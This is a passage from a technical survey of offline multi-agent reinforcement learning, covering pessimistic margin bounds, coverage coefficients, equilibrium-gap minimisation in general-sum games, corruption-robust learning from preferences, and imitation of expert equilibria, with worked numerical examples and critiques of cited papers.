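The theorems depend on very large margins, however. PNVI's Hoeffding margin is $4H\sqrt{\ln(HSAB/\delta)/n}$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. For ten steps, 100 states, ten actions per player and $\delta = 0.01$, PNVI treats a cell with fewer than about 260 records as if it had none. Anyone who uses smaller margins to get a less cautious policy can no longer rely on the bound.

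Dependent records make margins too small without any visible sign. If the 400 records of $(a_1,b_2)$ were four records copied a hundred times each, the correct margin would be 0.5 instead of 0.05. Selecting records by their outcome is worse. In a log that keeps only the games Max won, Max appears to win every time in every cell, and collecting more records makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

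The algorithms differ in how much dependence they allow in the data. Yan and colleagues assume that all transitions are drawn independently, but consecutive steps of an episode are dependent. Keeping one random transition from each episode would satisfy the assumption, but would discard 99% of the data if episodes have 100 steps. PNVI's analysis assumes independent episodes from a fixed logging policy. Zhong and colleagues allow the players who generate the data to adapt to earlier episodes, even adversarially, but filtering the log by outcome violates their condition too.

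PMVI has a further weak point, the feature map. Its guarantee requires rewards and transitions to be exactly linear in the features, and the margins don't allow for any deviation from this. Suppose the true game is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

the dataset has unlimited records of every cell except $(a_2,b_1)$, and the learner wrongly assumes that payoffs are sums of one number per action. It infers that the missing cell is worth 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so it believes it is playing $M_1$. It outputs $(a_1,b_1)$ and reports a gap of almost zero. In fact Max could switch to $a_2$ and earn 1 instead of 0.5. A learner that estimated each cell separately would have reported a bound of 0.25, which is exactly the gap of the policies it would have chosen.

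## Offline learning with many players or large state spaces

The zero-sum algorithms let each player prepare for the worst possible opponent, which works because the opponent gains whatever the player loses. In a general-sum game, this approach can fail even if the learner knows every payoff.

In the Bach/Stravinsky game with halved payoffs, player 1 earns 1 and player 2 earns 0.5 if both choose Bach. If both choose Stravinsky, player 1 earns 0.5 and player 2 earns 1. Otherwise they earn nothing. The most either player can guarantee itself is 1/3, which player 1 does by choosing Bach with probability 1/3 and player 2 by choosing Bach with probability 2/3. If both do this, each earns exactly 1/3. But either player could earn 2/3 by deviating alone, player 1 by always choosing Bach and player 2 by always choosing Stravinsky.

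Equilibria can also have different payoffs, so there is no single value to estimate from above and below. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, both players choosing Bach and both choosing Stravinsky are equilibria with different payoffs. If each player follows a different equilibrium, both earn nothing.

### Minimising an upper estimate of the gap

For general-sum games, Cui and Du therefore choose the policy profile with the smallest value of

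$$\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi) = \sum_i \Big( \overline V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}} - \underline V_i^{\pi} \Big).$$

The first term is an upper estimate of what player $i$ could earn by deviating, and the second is a lower estimate of what player $i$ earns now. If both estimates are valid, the sum is at least the players' true total gain from deviating.

Let $\hat\pi$ be the profile that minimises this estimate, and let $\pi^*$ be an equilibrium. The true gap of $\hat\pi$ is at most $\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\hat\pi)$, which is at most $\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi^*)$. Since no player can gain by deviating from $\pi^*$, its estimated gap consists only of error margins. These margins are small if the dataset has unilateral coverage around $\pi^*$.

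Suppose a dataset has no records of "both Stravinsky" in the halved game but many of every other outcome. Suppose also that the margins are 0.05 and all estimates are cut off at 0 and 1. For "both Bach", player 1's term is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 and player 2's is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so the estimated gap is 0.15. For "both Stravinsky", the estimated gap is 2, because each player's payoff could be anything from 0 to 1. The learner returns "both Bach" because it has the smallest estimated gap of all profiles, so the data determine which equilibrium the learner selects.

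### One margin for a whole strategy

The pessimistic algorithms for zero-sum games give every joint action its own margin. With many players, these margins add up to far more than the real uncertainty. Cui and Du explain why with an averaging problem. If a learner estimates the average of $k$ quantities from $n/k$ records of each, each estimate has an error of about $\sqrt{k/n}$. These errors partly cancel, so the average has an error of only about $1/\sqrt n$. Averaging the $k$ separate margins ignores this cancellation.

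The strategy-wise bonus attaches one margin to the whole mixture of joint actions. For a one-step game, and without constants, the two margins for a profile $\pi$ are

$$\sum_{\boldsymbol a} \frac{\pi(\boldsymbol a)}{\sqrt{n(\boldsymbol a)}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\log N \sum_{\boldsymbol a} \frac{\pi(\boldsymbol a)^2}{n(\boldsymbol a)}} ,$$

where $n(\boldsymbol a)$ is the number of records of joint action $\boldsymbol a$. The factor $\log N$ is necessary because the second margin must hold for all strategies at once, and $N$ is the number of strategies in a fine grid. Describing a profile takes one probability for each action of each player, so $\log N$ is roughly the sum of the action counts.

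Five players with four actions each have $4^5 = 1{,}024$ joint actions but only $5 \times 4 = 20$ individual actions. Suppose the dataset has 100 records of every joint action and each player chooses each of their actions with equal probability.

- With separate margins, each joint action has a margin of 0.1, so their average is also 0.1.
- The strategy-wise margin is $\sqrt{20/102{,}400}$, or about 0.014.

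The strategy-wise margin is about seven times smaller, so reaching the same accuracy takes about 51 times less data (1,024/20).

If the players use a deterministic profile, there is no averaging, and the strategy-wise margin becomes the larger one. It is $0.1 \cdot \sqrt{20}$, or about 0.45, while the separate margin is still 0.1. A learner that knows some equilibrium is deterministic can search only the 1,024 deterministic profiles, which lowers $\log N$ to about 7 and the strategy-wise margin to 0.26. Cui and Du's bounds hold for any such restricted class.

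For a Markov game with $m$ players, their main theorem requires about

$$\frac{m^2 H^4 S^2\, C^* \sum_j A_j}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes for a total gap of $\epsilon$. (A corollary in the same paper omits the factor $m^2$.) One factor of $S$ arises because the values of the next step depend on the profile under evaluation, so the margins have to hold for every possible list of next-step values. For ten steps, 100 states, five players with four actions each and $C^* = 20$, a total gap of 1 takes about $10^{12}$ episodes. Each player's payoff can be as high as 10 here. With the product of the action counts in place of their sum, it would take about $5 \times 10^{13}$.

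The same bonus works in two-player zero-sum games, where it also allows fast computation. The game in each state no longer has a saddle point, because the margin is not linear in the players' probabilities. But Max's pessimistic value is concave in Min's strategy, so Min always has a best reply that uses a single action. The learner therefore only has to compare Min's $B$ actions, and it can find Max's best strategy with gradient steps.

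### The exponential factor inside the coverage coefficient

Finding a Nash equilibrium by playing the game can require a number of samples exponential in the number of players. Cui and Du's bound is consistent with this because a dataset with a small $C^*$ already contains information about where an equilibrium is.

But Zhan, Fujimoto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL* that $C^*$ itself can be exponentially large. Suppose all players chose uniformly among four actions when generating the data. If the equilibrium is deterministic and there are five players, its joint action makes up one record in 1,024, so $C^*$ is 1,024. With 20 players, $C^*$ is about $10^{12}$. If the players randomise evenly in equilibrium, $C^*$ is 4 for any number of players. The strategy-wise bonus is therefore most useful when the equilibrium is mixed and the logged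 play resembled it.

### Large state spaces

When there are too many states to count visits to each one, the learner needs a model that generalises between them. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on general function approximation, assume a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate Q functions and a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies. They define the gap for three kinds of equilibrium with one formula:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \max_i \max_{\pi^\dagger \in \Pi_i^\dagger(\pi)} \big( V_i^{\pi^\dagger} - V_i^{\pi} \big) .$$

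For Nash equilibria and CCE, the set of allowed deviations $\Pi_i^\dagger(\pi)$ contains every switch to another policy in the class. For correlated equilibria, it contains rules for replacing recommended actions.

To estimate the gap, the algorithm tests which candidate functions are consistent with the data. A correct Q function for policy $\pi$ equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For candidates $f'$ and $f$, let

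$$\mathcal L(f', f) = \frac1n \sum_{(s,\boldsymbol a,r,s')} \big( f'(s,\boldsymbol a) - r_i - \gamma f(s',\pi) \big)^2 ,$$

where $f(s',\pi)$ is the average of $f$ when the players follow $\pi$ in $s'$.

1. For each player and policy, keep every $f$ for which $\mathcal L(f,f) - \min_{f'} \mathcal L(f',f)$ is below a threshold proportional to $1/n$.
2. Take the largest and smallest value that the remaining functions give to the starting state. These are the upper and lower estimates of the policy's payoff.
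3. Insert the estimates into the gap formula, and choose the policy with the smallest result.

The subtraction in step 1 removes errors due to chance. Suppose an action earns nothing and leads to states worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The correct Q value is 0.45, but its squared error on every record is about 0.2. No other prediction has a smaller average error, so the subtraction leaves the correct function with an error close to zero.

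The resulting gap is of order

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal F||\Pi^{\mathrm{ext}}|/\delta)}{n}} ,$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $\Pi^{\mathrm{ext}}$ contains the candidate policies and their deviations. The number of states doesn't appear. The coefficient $C$ compares the candidates' Bellman errors (their violations of the Q function's defining equation) under the target policies with those on the data. It can be finite even if the target policies visit states that the data lack, provided that functions with small errors on the data also have small errors there.

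This bound makes two assumptions about $\mathcal F$, and it gains extra error terms if they hold only approximately. The first is that $\mathcal F$ contains the Q function of every policy under consideration. The second is that $\mathcal F$ is complete, meaning that for every $f$ in $\mathcal F$, the expected reward plus the discounted next-state value that $f$ predicts is also in $\mathcal F$. Completeness is hard to guarantee because adding a function to $\mathcal F$ can destroy it.

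### Which deviations need accurate estimates

The analysis also shows that the learner need not estimate every deviation accurately. What matters is the deviation with the highest upper estimate. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the matrix game

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.75 & 0.75 \\ 0.25 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose equilibrium is the top left cell if Max chooses the row. (Their text swaps the two players' aims, but then the cell would not be an equilibrium.)

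Suppose half the records are of the equilibrium, and each of the four one-player deviations makes up 0.1% of the data. For a gap of 0.01, a bound based on unilateral coverage requires about $1/(0.001 \cdot 0.01^2) = 10^7$ records, ignoring constants and logarithms. But about 1,000 records are enough to show that the deviations lose. Only the equilibrium's payoff then needs a precise estimate, which takes about $1/(0.5 \cdot 0.01^2) = 20{,}000$ records. The same reasoning explains why four records of each deviation were enough in $M_1$.

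The exponential dependence on the number of players can return through the size of $\mathcal F$. With 100 states and five players who have four actions each, a complete table of Q values has 102,400 entries per player, and $\log|\mathcal F|$ grows in proportion to the number of entries. Zhang and colleagues give a variant that estimates only state values, so each player's table has 100 entries. The variant weights each record by the ratio of the joint action's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under the logging policy, which must be known. If the logging players chose uniformly and $\pi$ is deterministic, the variant uses about one record in 1,024 and gives it a weight of 1,024. For small state spaces, its sample bound has one less factor of $S$ and one more factor of $H$ than Cui and Du's.

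### Finding the minimiser

These bounds cover how much data is needed, but not how much computation. Cui and Du's estimated gap is quick to compute for one profile by working backwards through the steps, but finding the profile with the smallest estimate may require checking every profile. For example, if five players each have four actions and choose probabilities in multiples of 0.1, each player has 286 strategies in a single state, which gives about $2 \times 10^{12}$ profiles.

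More data would not make the search easier, because as the margins shrink, the estimated gap approaches the players' true total gain from deviating. A fast method for minimising that gap would therefore also find Nash equilibria of general-sum matrix games, which is PPAD-hard. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm has the same limitation and must also search through the candidate functions for each policy.

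CCE are easier in one-step games. With a separate margin for each joint action, each player's estimated gain is a maximum of linear functions of the joint distribution, so a linear program can minimise the players' total estimated gain. It has one variable per joint action, or 1,024 in the example. For games with several steps, Cui and Du (2022) and Zhang and colleagues (2023) left efficient offline learning of CCE as an open problem, even for small state spaces.

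### Rewards that involve few players at a time

One way to avoid both exponential factors is to restrict the rewards. Zhan and colleagues say a player's reward function has interaction rank $K$ if it is a sum of terms that each involve that player and at most $K-1$ others. Polymatrix games, for example, have rank 2.

A model of such rewards remains accurate when the players change their policies. Suppose each of $N$ players makes any action at most $C$ times as likely as in the data. The squared error of a general reward model can then grow by a factor of $C^N$. With interaction rank $K$, the factor is at most of order $(2(N-1))^{2(K-1)} C^K$. For $C = 4$ and $K = 2$, both formulas give 1,024 for five players, but for 20 players the first gives about $10^{12}$ and the second about 23,000.

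The learning algorithm is decentralised. In each round, every player shifts probability towards actions that the reward model rates highly against the others' current policies, and pays a penalty for moving away from the logging policy. In one-step games, this finds a CCE with a gap of order

$$C \big( (2N^2)^{K-1} e \big)^{1/(3K-1)} ,$$

where $e$ is the squared error of the reward model on the data. For $K = 2$, halving the gap requires an error 32 times smaller. With 20 players and $C = 4$, a gap of 0.1 requires an error of about $10^{-11}$, so the bound is polynomial but still far from practical. The algorithm also works for Markov games in which each player has a local state that only that player's actions affect.

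The coverage condition is easy to check because it concerns one player at a time, but the logging players must also have chosen their actions independently. The diagonal dataset for $M_1$ and $M_2$ meets the coverage condition but violates independence. In a one-step zero-sum polymatrix game, the players' marginals of this CCE also form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

When the learner does not know $K$, *Rank Without an Oracle* selects it from the logs by testing all candidate models on the same set of profiles. The set includes the solutions these models lead to and the profiles that result when one player deviates from one of those solutions.

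### Nash at a fast rate or CCE with a fast algorithm

Chen and Zhang's results for one-step games with a KL penalty show the conflict between data and computation most clearly. They analyse two algorithms that fit the rewards by least squares and use no margins. GANE computes an exact Nash equilibrium of the estimated penalised game. GAMD lets the players adjust their policies for $T$ rounds and returns the mixture of all the profiles they used, which is an approximate CCE. The error bounds, without logarithms, are

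$$\frac{m\,\eta\, C_{\mathrm{uni}}\, e^{\eta m}}{n} \quad \text{for GANE} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{m\eta}{T} + m \sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{uni}}\, e^{\eta m}}{n}} \quad \text{for GAMD},$$

where the penalty has weight $1/\eta$ and $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ measures coverage around the reference policy. For five players, $\eta = 1$, $C_{\mathrm{uni}} = 4$ and a million records, these are about 0.003 and 0.12 if $T$ is large.

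A Nash equilibrium is the harder target but has the faster rate because its errors cancel. In the estimated game, each player's equilibrium policy is also the best response, so the errors in the values of the current policy and the best response are averages over the same joint distribution, with opposite signs. The remaining errors are squared and shrink as $1/n$. In a CCE, the current policy may be correlated, while a deviating player acts independently of the signal, so the two averages are over different distributions and do not cancel. *Beyond Pessimism* had obtained the $1/n$ rate for zero-sum games using the symmetry of their payoffs, but Chen and Zhang's proof requires only that players randomise independently.

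GANE has no fast algorithm in general, but one exists if the penalty is strong enough. With $m$ players and payoffs between 0 and 1, the players' penalised best responses form a contraction when $\eta < 2/(m-1)$, so iterating them converges to the equilibrium. For five players the condition is $\eta < 0.5$, which keeps each action at most about 1.65 times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

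In an $\alpha$-potential game, where one function tracks every player's gains to within $\alpha$, independent updates can find a Nash equilibrium for weaker penalties too. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* gives such an algorithm for one-step games. After fitting the rewards, each player repeatedly replaces the current policy with

$$\pi_i^{\mathrm{new}} \;\propto\; \big(\pi_i\big)^{1-w} \big(\pi_i^\dagger\big)^{w} ,$$

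where $\pi_i^\dagger$ is the player's penalised best response in the estimated game and $w$ is between 0 and 1. These updates raise the potential until the steps become small. A small step means that the policy is already close to the best response, so the errors nearly cancel, as they do for GANE. The algorithm stops at a random round and returns the policies from that round.

The expected total gap is of order

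$$\frac{m^{3/2}}{\sqrt T} + m\alpha + \frac{m\,\eta\, C_{\mathrm{uni}}\, e^{\eta(m-1)}}{n} .$$

Reaching the $1/n$ rate takes at least $n^2$ rounds, which is 100 million for 10,000 records. The term $m\alpha$ doesn't shrink with more data or more rounds. With five players and $\alpha = 0.02$, it is 0.1. As with the other penalised methods, the gap is measured in the penalised game.

### Preferences with corrupted records

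*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* studies games with several steps and data that do not contain rewards. Each record consists of two episodes and, for every player, a label showing which episode that player prefers. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which player $i$ prefers episode $\tau$ to $\tau'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i(\tau) - R_i(\tau'))}} ,$$

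where $R_i$ is the player's total reward. An attacker who sees the whole dataset may change a fraction $\rho$ of the records in any way. Rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

The algorithms first estimate the rewards with a trimmed form of logistic regression, which limits the influence of corrupted records. They then compute upper and lower Q values by robust regression and look for a policy with a small estimated gap. The data must cover the transitions, and the compared episodes must differ enough for the algorithms to estimate the rewards. For example, if both episodes in every pair contain the same action in the same state, the algorithms cannot estimate the reward for that action in that state from the labels.

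With uniform coverage, corruption adds to the Nash gap an error of order $\rho^{1-o(1)}$, which is almost proportional to $\rho$. With unilateral coverage, the added error is of order $\sqrt\rho$. If 1% of the records are corrupted, $\rho$ is 0.01 and $\sqrt\rho$ is 0.1. The sampling error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, but collecting more data does not reduce the error from corruption. It is not known whether $\sqrt\rho$ is the best possible rate with unilateral coverage.

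The theorem for uniform coverage also contains a factor of at least $e^H$, which the paper's summary table leaves out. For ten steps, $e^H$ is about 22,000, so the bound is informative only if far fewer than one record in a thousand is corrupted. The factor probably arises because labels become nearly certain when two episodes differ greatly in reward, and then carry little information about the size of the difference.

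Both Nash algorithms evaluate every joint policy, so they are impractical. The paper's third algorithm therefore computes an approximate CCE instead. It works backwards from the last step and has the players run a no-regret algorithm, Optimistic Hedge, in each state. After $T$ rounds this adds an error of order $Hm^2/T$, and the error from corruption is still of order $\sqrt\rho$. The running time contains the term $(md)^{\log(1/\rho)}$ for $m$ players and $d$ features. With five players, 20 features and 1% corruption, this is about $10^9$ if the logarithm is natural. The stated running time does not depend on the number of states, although the algorithm as written solves a game in each one.

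The theorem for this algorithm assumes that the dataset covers one Nash equilibrium and the deviations from it, which seems too weak for a method that works backwards. For example, in a two-step game, two players each first choose whether to continue or leave. If only one leaves, the leaver gets 0.85, the other gets 0.5, and the game ends. If both continue, each then plays Bold or Safe. If both play Bold, they get 1 each, and if both play Safe, they get 0.7 each. If they choose differently, the Bold player gets 0 and the Safe player gets 0.8. The dataset covers everything except both players leaving.

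Continuing and then playing Bold is an equilibrium, and the data cover it and all its one-player deviations. But a no-regret algorithm that starts from even probabilities at the second step will favour Safe, which earns 0.75 on average, over Bold, which earns 0.5. Both players end up playing Safe, so continuing is worth only 0.7 and each player would rather leave if the other continues. Whether both should leave depends on the payoff missing from the data, so no learner can reliably choose first-step actions that make this policy an equilibrium. Minimising the estimated gap of the whole game avoids the problem because it can select the covered equilibrium for both steps together. The problem cannot arise in a zero-sum game, because all equilibria of the second step have the same value.

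## Learning an equilibrium from records of expert play

The offline algorithms described so far need records of deviations because they have to infer which actions are good. If the recorded players were already at a Nash equilibrium, a learner can copy them instead. This approach, called multi-agent imitation learning, does not require recorded rewards.

In the matrix game $M_1$, for example, experts always play $(a_1,b_1)$. Their records contain no deviations, so $C^*$ is infinite. But a learner who knows that the players were at equilibrium can output $(a_1,b_1)$, which has a Nash gap of zero. Copying the experts also avoids the computational obstacles of general-sum games, since they have already found an equilibrium. The learner has to assume that they did, because it can't verify this from records without rewards.

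### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to copy an expert. For each player and state, the learner counts how often the expert chose each action and uses these frequencies as the policy. In a state without records, it picks an action uniformly at random. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) states that this is enough for good performance with a single player, because a player who acts like the expert mostly stays in states the expert visited. In a two-player game, however, an opponent can steer play into states the expert did not visit.

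Consider a game with three states, Start, Quiet and Trap. In Start, only Min has a choice. Left leads to Quiet and Right leads to Trap, and play then stays in whichever state Min chose for ten steps. All rewards in Quiet are zero. At each step in Trap, Max picks one of two actions. The correct one gives Max a reward of 0.1 and the wrong one gives a reward of −1.

The expert Max knows the correct action in Trap, so the expert Min would lose by entering it and always goes left. Trap therefore never appears in the records. The cloned policies reproduce the experts' play perfectly and earn zero, as the experts did. But in Trap the cloned Max can only guess, and it loses 0.45 per step on average. Min can gain 4.5 in total by going right, so the Nash gap is 4.5.

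No other method of learning from these records does better. Two versions of the game that differ only in which action is right produce identical records, so a learner picks the first action with the same probability $p$ in both. Max then earns $1.1p - 1$ per step in one version and $0.1 - 1.1p$ in the other. These add up to −0.9, so Max loses at least 0.45 per step in at least one version. Knowing the transition probabilities would not help, because they are the same in both versions.

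### Matching value or matching resistance to deviation

The cloned policies match the experts' payoffs but not their resistance to deviation. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) separate these two aims for a mediator who recommends actions to several players, such as a navigation app that sends drivers along different routes. The value gap is the most that any player loses when everyone follows the learned recommendations instead of the experts'. The regret gap is how much more a player could gain by disobeying the learned recommendations than by disobeying the experts'.

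Write $\hat\pi$ for the learned policy, $\pi^E$ for the experts' policy, and a superscript $\phi$ for the same policy after player $i$ deviates. Player $i$'s gain from deviating is

$$V_i(\hat\pi^{\phi}) - V_i(\hat\pi) = \big[V_i(\hat\pi^{\phi}) - V_i(\pi^{E,\phi})\big] + \big[V_i(\pi^{E,\phi}) - V_i(\pi^{E})\big] + \big[V_i(\pi^{E}) - V_i(\hat\pi)\big].$$

For Min's deviation to Trap, the three brackets are 5.5, −1 and 0. The 0 is the change in value when everyone obeys, and the −1 is what Min would get by entering Trap against the expert. The 5.5 depends entirely on what the learner does in a state the experts never visited, so copying the experts better in other states cannot reduce it. Tang and colleagues proved that a learner can match exactly how often the experts visit each state and take each action there, and still have a regret gap proportional to the horizon.

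A small regret gap does not guarantee a small value gap either. In Bach or Stravinsky, suppose the experts always choose "both Bach" and the learner outputs "both Stravinsky". Neither player can gain by deviating from either outcome, but player 1's payoff falls from 2 to 1. But if the regrets match for every reward function and every deviation, the values match too.

Tang and colleagues give two algorithms that control the regret gap. MALICE reweights the records and requires the experts to visit every state. BLADES queries the experts about what they would do after a deviation. Both enumerate every rule a player could use to replace recommended actions, which is impractical: with ten states and three actions, each player has $3^{30}$ such rules, or about $2 \times 10^{14}$.

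### How much coverage cloning needs

Cloning can work if the experts sometimes visit the states where a deviating player would take them. Let $d^{\pi}(s)$ be the discounted fraction of time that play spends in state $s$ under $\pi$. For any pair of policies, Freihaut and colleagues define the single policy deviation concentrability coefficient as

$$C(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \max\left\{ \max_{\pi_2' \in \mathrm{br}(\pi_1)} \max_s \frac{d^{\pi_1^E,\pi_2'}(s)}{d^{\pi^E}(s)} , \; \max_{\pi_1' \in \mathrm{br}(\pi_2)} \max_s \frac{d^{\pi_1',\pi_2^E}(s)}{d^{\pi^E}(s)} \right\},$$

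where $\mathrm{br}(\pi_1)$ is the set of Min's best responses to $\pi_1$. The deviating player responds to $\pi_1$ or $\pi_2$, but the formula counts the states that this response reaches against an expert. It counts only states, while $C^*$ also counts actions, because a cloner needs to know what the experts do in a state and not what every action there would earn.

The coefficient of the experts' own policies, $C(\pi^E)$, covers only deviations that cost the deviating player nothing against an expert. Since the cloned policies may contain errors, the guarantee for cloning uses $C_{\max}$, the largest coefficient of any pair of policies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the Nash gap after $N$ recorded episodes is at most

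$$C_{\max}\, \frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sqrt{\frac{S A_{\max} \log^2(2S/\delta)}{N}} ,$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the larger of the two action counts. The proof has four steps.

1. The experts' policies are best responses to each other. The gap is therefore at most the sum of two errors, namely what a deviating Max gains because Min is a clone instead of an expert, and the same for a deviating Min.
2. Each error is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the total discounted copying error in the states that the deviating player reaches against an expert.
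3. Those states may be rare in the records. Averaging over the recorded states instead costs a factor of at most $C_{\max}$.
4. In a state with $n$ records, the copying error is about $\sqrt{A_{\max}/n}$.

Changing the right action's payoff in the Trap game from 0.1 to 0 illustrates the third step. Min then loses nothing by entering Trap, and the experts are still at equilibrium if Min does so in 0.1% of games. A dataset of 100 games has a 90% chance of containing no record of Trap. Without such a record, the clone guesses wrongly half the time in Trap. This would cause errors in only 0.05% of games if Min kept entering as rarely as before, but Min can enter every time, which raises the figure to 50%. The ratio of these two error rates, 1,000, is $C_{\max}$.

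Reaching a gap of $\epsilon$ takes $C_{\max}^2 S A_{\max}/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 states, ten actions per player, $\gamma = 0.9$, $C_{\max} = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is $4 \times 10^{11}$ episodes. Tang and colleagues' bound for cloning requires the experts to visit every state with at least some frequency $\beta$. $C_{\max}$ is at most $1/\beta$, and it can be finite even if the experts never visit some states.

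The guarantee extends to general-sum games with $n$ players. The number of episodes needed grows with $n^2$ and with the sum of the players' action counts, which is 100 for ten players with ten actions each. The exponential lower bound for learning by play does not apply to cloning because the records already contain the equilibrium, although $C_{\max}$ may still be large.

### What no amount of copying can fix

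If the right action in Trap earns 0 and the expert Min never goes there, entering Trap is still a best response to the expert Max, so $C(\pi^E)$ is infinite. Freihaut and colleagues proved that for every algorithm that learns only from records, there is a zero-sum game with infinite $C(\pi^E)$ on which the gap is of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, however large the dataset.

In their construction, the experts' first actions lead to a harmless part of the game, but a deviation by either player leads to a gating state where each player has one safe action. If both choose other actions, one of them loses a fixed amount at every later step. The learner has no records of the gating state, so it picks the safe one of $A$ actions with an average probability of only $1/A$. Each pair of actions leads to a different state, so a learner who knows the transitions still can't tell which action is safe. Tang and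 colleagues' game lacks this feature, so a learner who knows its transitions can pick the action that leads back to states in the records.

Freihaut and colleagues left open whether a finite $C(\pi^E)$ is enough to learn an equilibrium from the records. It is not enough in the original Trap game, where the right action earns 0.1. Min's only best response to the expert Max is to go left, so $C(\pi^E)$ is 1. But the best response to a clone that guesses is to enter Trap, so $C_{\max}$ is infinite and learning fails.

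*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion with a three-state game of this shape. It also gives a lower bound of order $C_{\max}/\epsilon^2$ on the number of records. The game as printed does not quite prove either result. In its third state, Max wins if the players' actions match and loses otherwise, with one payoff changed slightly. Max can secure 0 there, the value of the whole game, by choosing actions uniformly at random. Lopsided payoffs like those in Trap repair the first result. Subtracting the value of optimal play from every payoff in the third state repairs the second. The lower bound then shows that cloning has the best possible dependence on $\epsilon$. It is unknown whether the number of records must grow with $C_{\max}$ or with its square.

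### Asking the experts

A learner that can query the experts during training no longer depends on which states the experts visited. MAIL-BRO, the simpler of Freihaut and colleagues' two algorithms, assumes a best-response oracle, which returns a best response to any policy.

1. The oracle returns a best response to each player's current policy.
2. The learner plays each current policy against the response to it and draws a state $s$ from the resulting play.
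3. It asks the expert for an action $a^E$ in that state and shifts probability towards it:
$$\pi_1^{\mathrm{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_1(a \mid s)\, e^{-\eta\,(\pi_1(a \mid s) - \mathbf 1[a = a^E])},$$
where $\eta$ is the step size and the indicator is 1 if $a = a^E$ and 0 otherwise.
4. After $K$ rounds, it returns the policies of a random round.

The best responses lead to exactly the states where an opponent would exploit the current policy, so the learner collects its data there. The average squared distance from the experts' action probabilities in these states shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$. The Nash gap is proportional to the square root of that distance, so it shrinks only as $K^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes 16 times as many queries. The oracle is also a strong assumption, because computing best responses requires knowing the rewards, which the learner does not.

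MURMAIL replaces the oracle with a "maximum uncertainty response", an opponent chosen to lead play to states where the learner's policy differs most from the expert's, rather than to win.

1. With Max's current policy $\pi_1$ fixed, Min faces a Markov decision process. The learner gives it an artificial reward, the squared distance between the action probabilities of $\pi_1$ and those of the expert Max.
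2. It estimates this reward by asking the expert for two independent actions $a$ and $a'$ in the same state and computing
$$\mathbf 1[a = a'] - 2\pi_1(a \mid s) + \sum_{a''} \pi_1(a'' \mid s)^2 .$$
3. A standard single-player learning algorithm, UCBVI, finds a policy for Min that earns a high artificial reward.
4. The learner plays $\pi_1$ against this policy, asks the expert for an action in a state it reaches, and updates $\pi_1$ as in MAIL-BRO. It treats Min's policy in the same way.

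For a clone that guesses in Trap, the estimate is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and it falls to 0 once the clone has learned the right action. UCBVI therefore sends Min into Trap, where the expert's answers are useful. But every round requires solving a new learning problem, which uses many queries.

MAIL-WARM, from *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, explores once at the beginning. For each state and step, it trains a policy for Max that reaches that state as often as possible against the expert Min. It then records the expert Min's actions against policies chosen at random from this collection, repeats the process with the roles exchanged, and runs behavioural cloning on the new records. It solves a fixed number of exploration problems, $SH$ for each player.

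The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The example has 100 states, ten actions per player, a horizon of ten steps (or $\gamma = 0.9$) and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

| Method | Expert data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | $C_{\max}^2 S A_{\max}/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ episodes | $10^9 \cdot C_{\max}^2$ |
| MAIL-BRO | $S A_{\max}^2/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^4)$ queries, plus the oracle | $10^{12}$ |
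| MURMAIL | $S^4 A_{\max}^5/((1-\gamma)^{12}\epsilon^8)$ queries | $10^{33}$ |
| MAIL-WARM | $H^7 S^3 A_{\max}^3/\epsilon^2$ queries | $10^{18}$ |

Counting ten expert moves per episode, cloning has a better bound than MAIL-WARM here as long as $C_{\max}$ is below about 10,000.

The experiments are small but show the same trade-off. Freihaut and colleagues tested cloning and MURMAIL on a seven-state version of their gating game. They mixed two equilibria in different proportions to keep $C(\pi^E)$ to at most 2, 1,000 or 10,000, or to make it infinite. Cloning failed in the infinite case, while MURMAIL reduced the gap. With finite coefficients, cloning could be more efficient. Cloning was also faster on a random ten-state game whose starting state was chosen uniformly at random.

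*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* reports tests on a 3 × 3 grid where two players race to a corner. Cloning was left with a constant gap, while the two interactive algorithms, MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM, kept improving. MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries.

### When records alone are enough

*Matching multiple experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) gives examples of games with many players in which even matching the experts' behaviour exactly fails, and shows how strategic dominance can overcome the problem. A policy is dominant if it is a best response to anything the other players might do. If every expert's policy is dominant, a player facing clones can do no better than play like an expert, which leads back to the recorded states. Going left in the Trap game is not dominant, because going right is better against a Max who guesses.

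Similarities between states can also make up for missing records. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) studies games whose rewards and transitions depend on known features, so a learner can apply what it learned in one state to states with similar features. The records then need to cover the relevant features rather than every state. If the features showed that the right action in Trap was the one experts chose in Quiet, records of Quiet would be enough.

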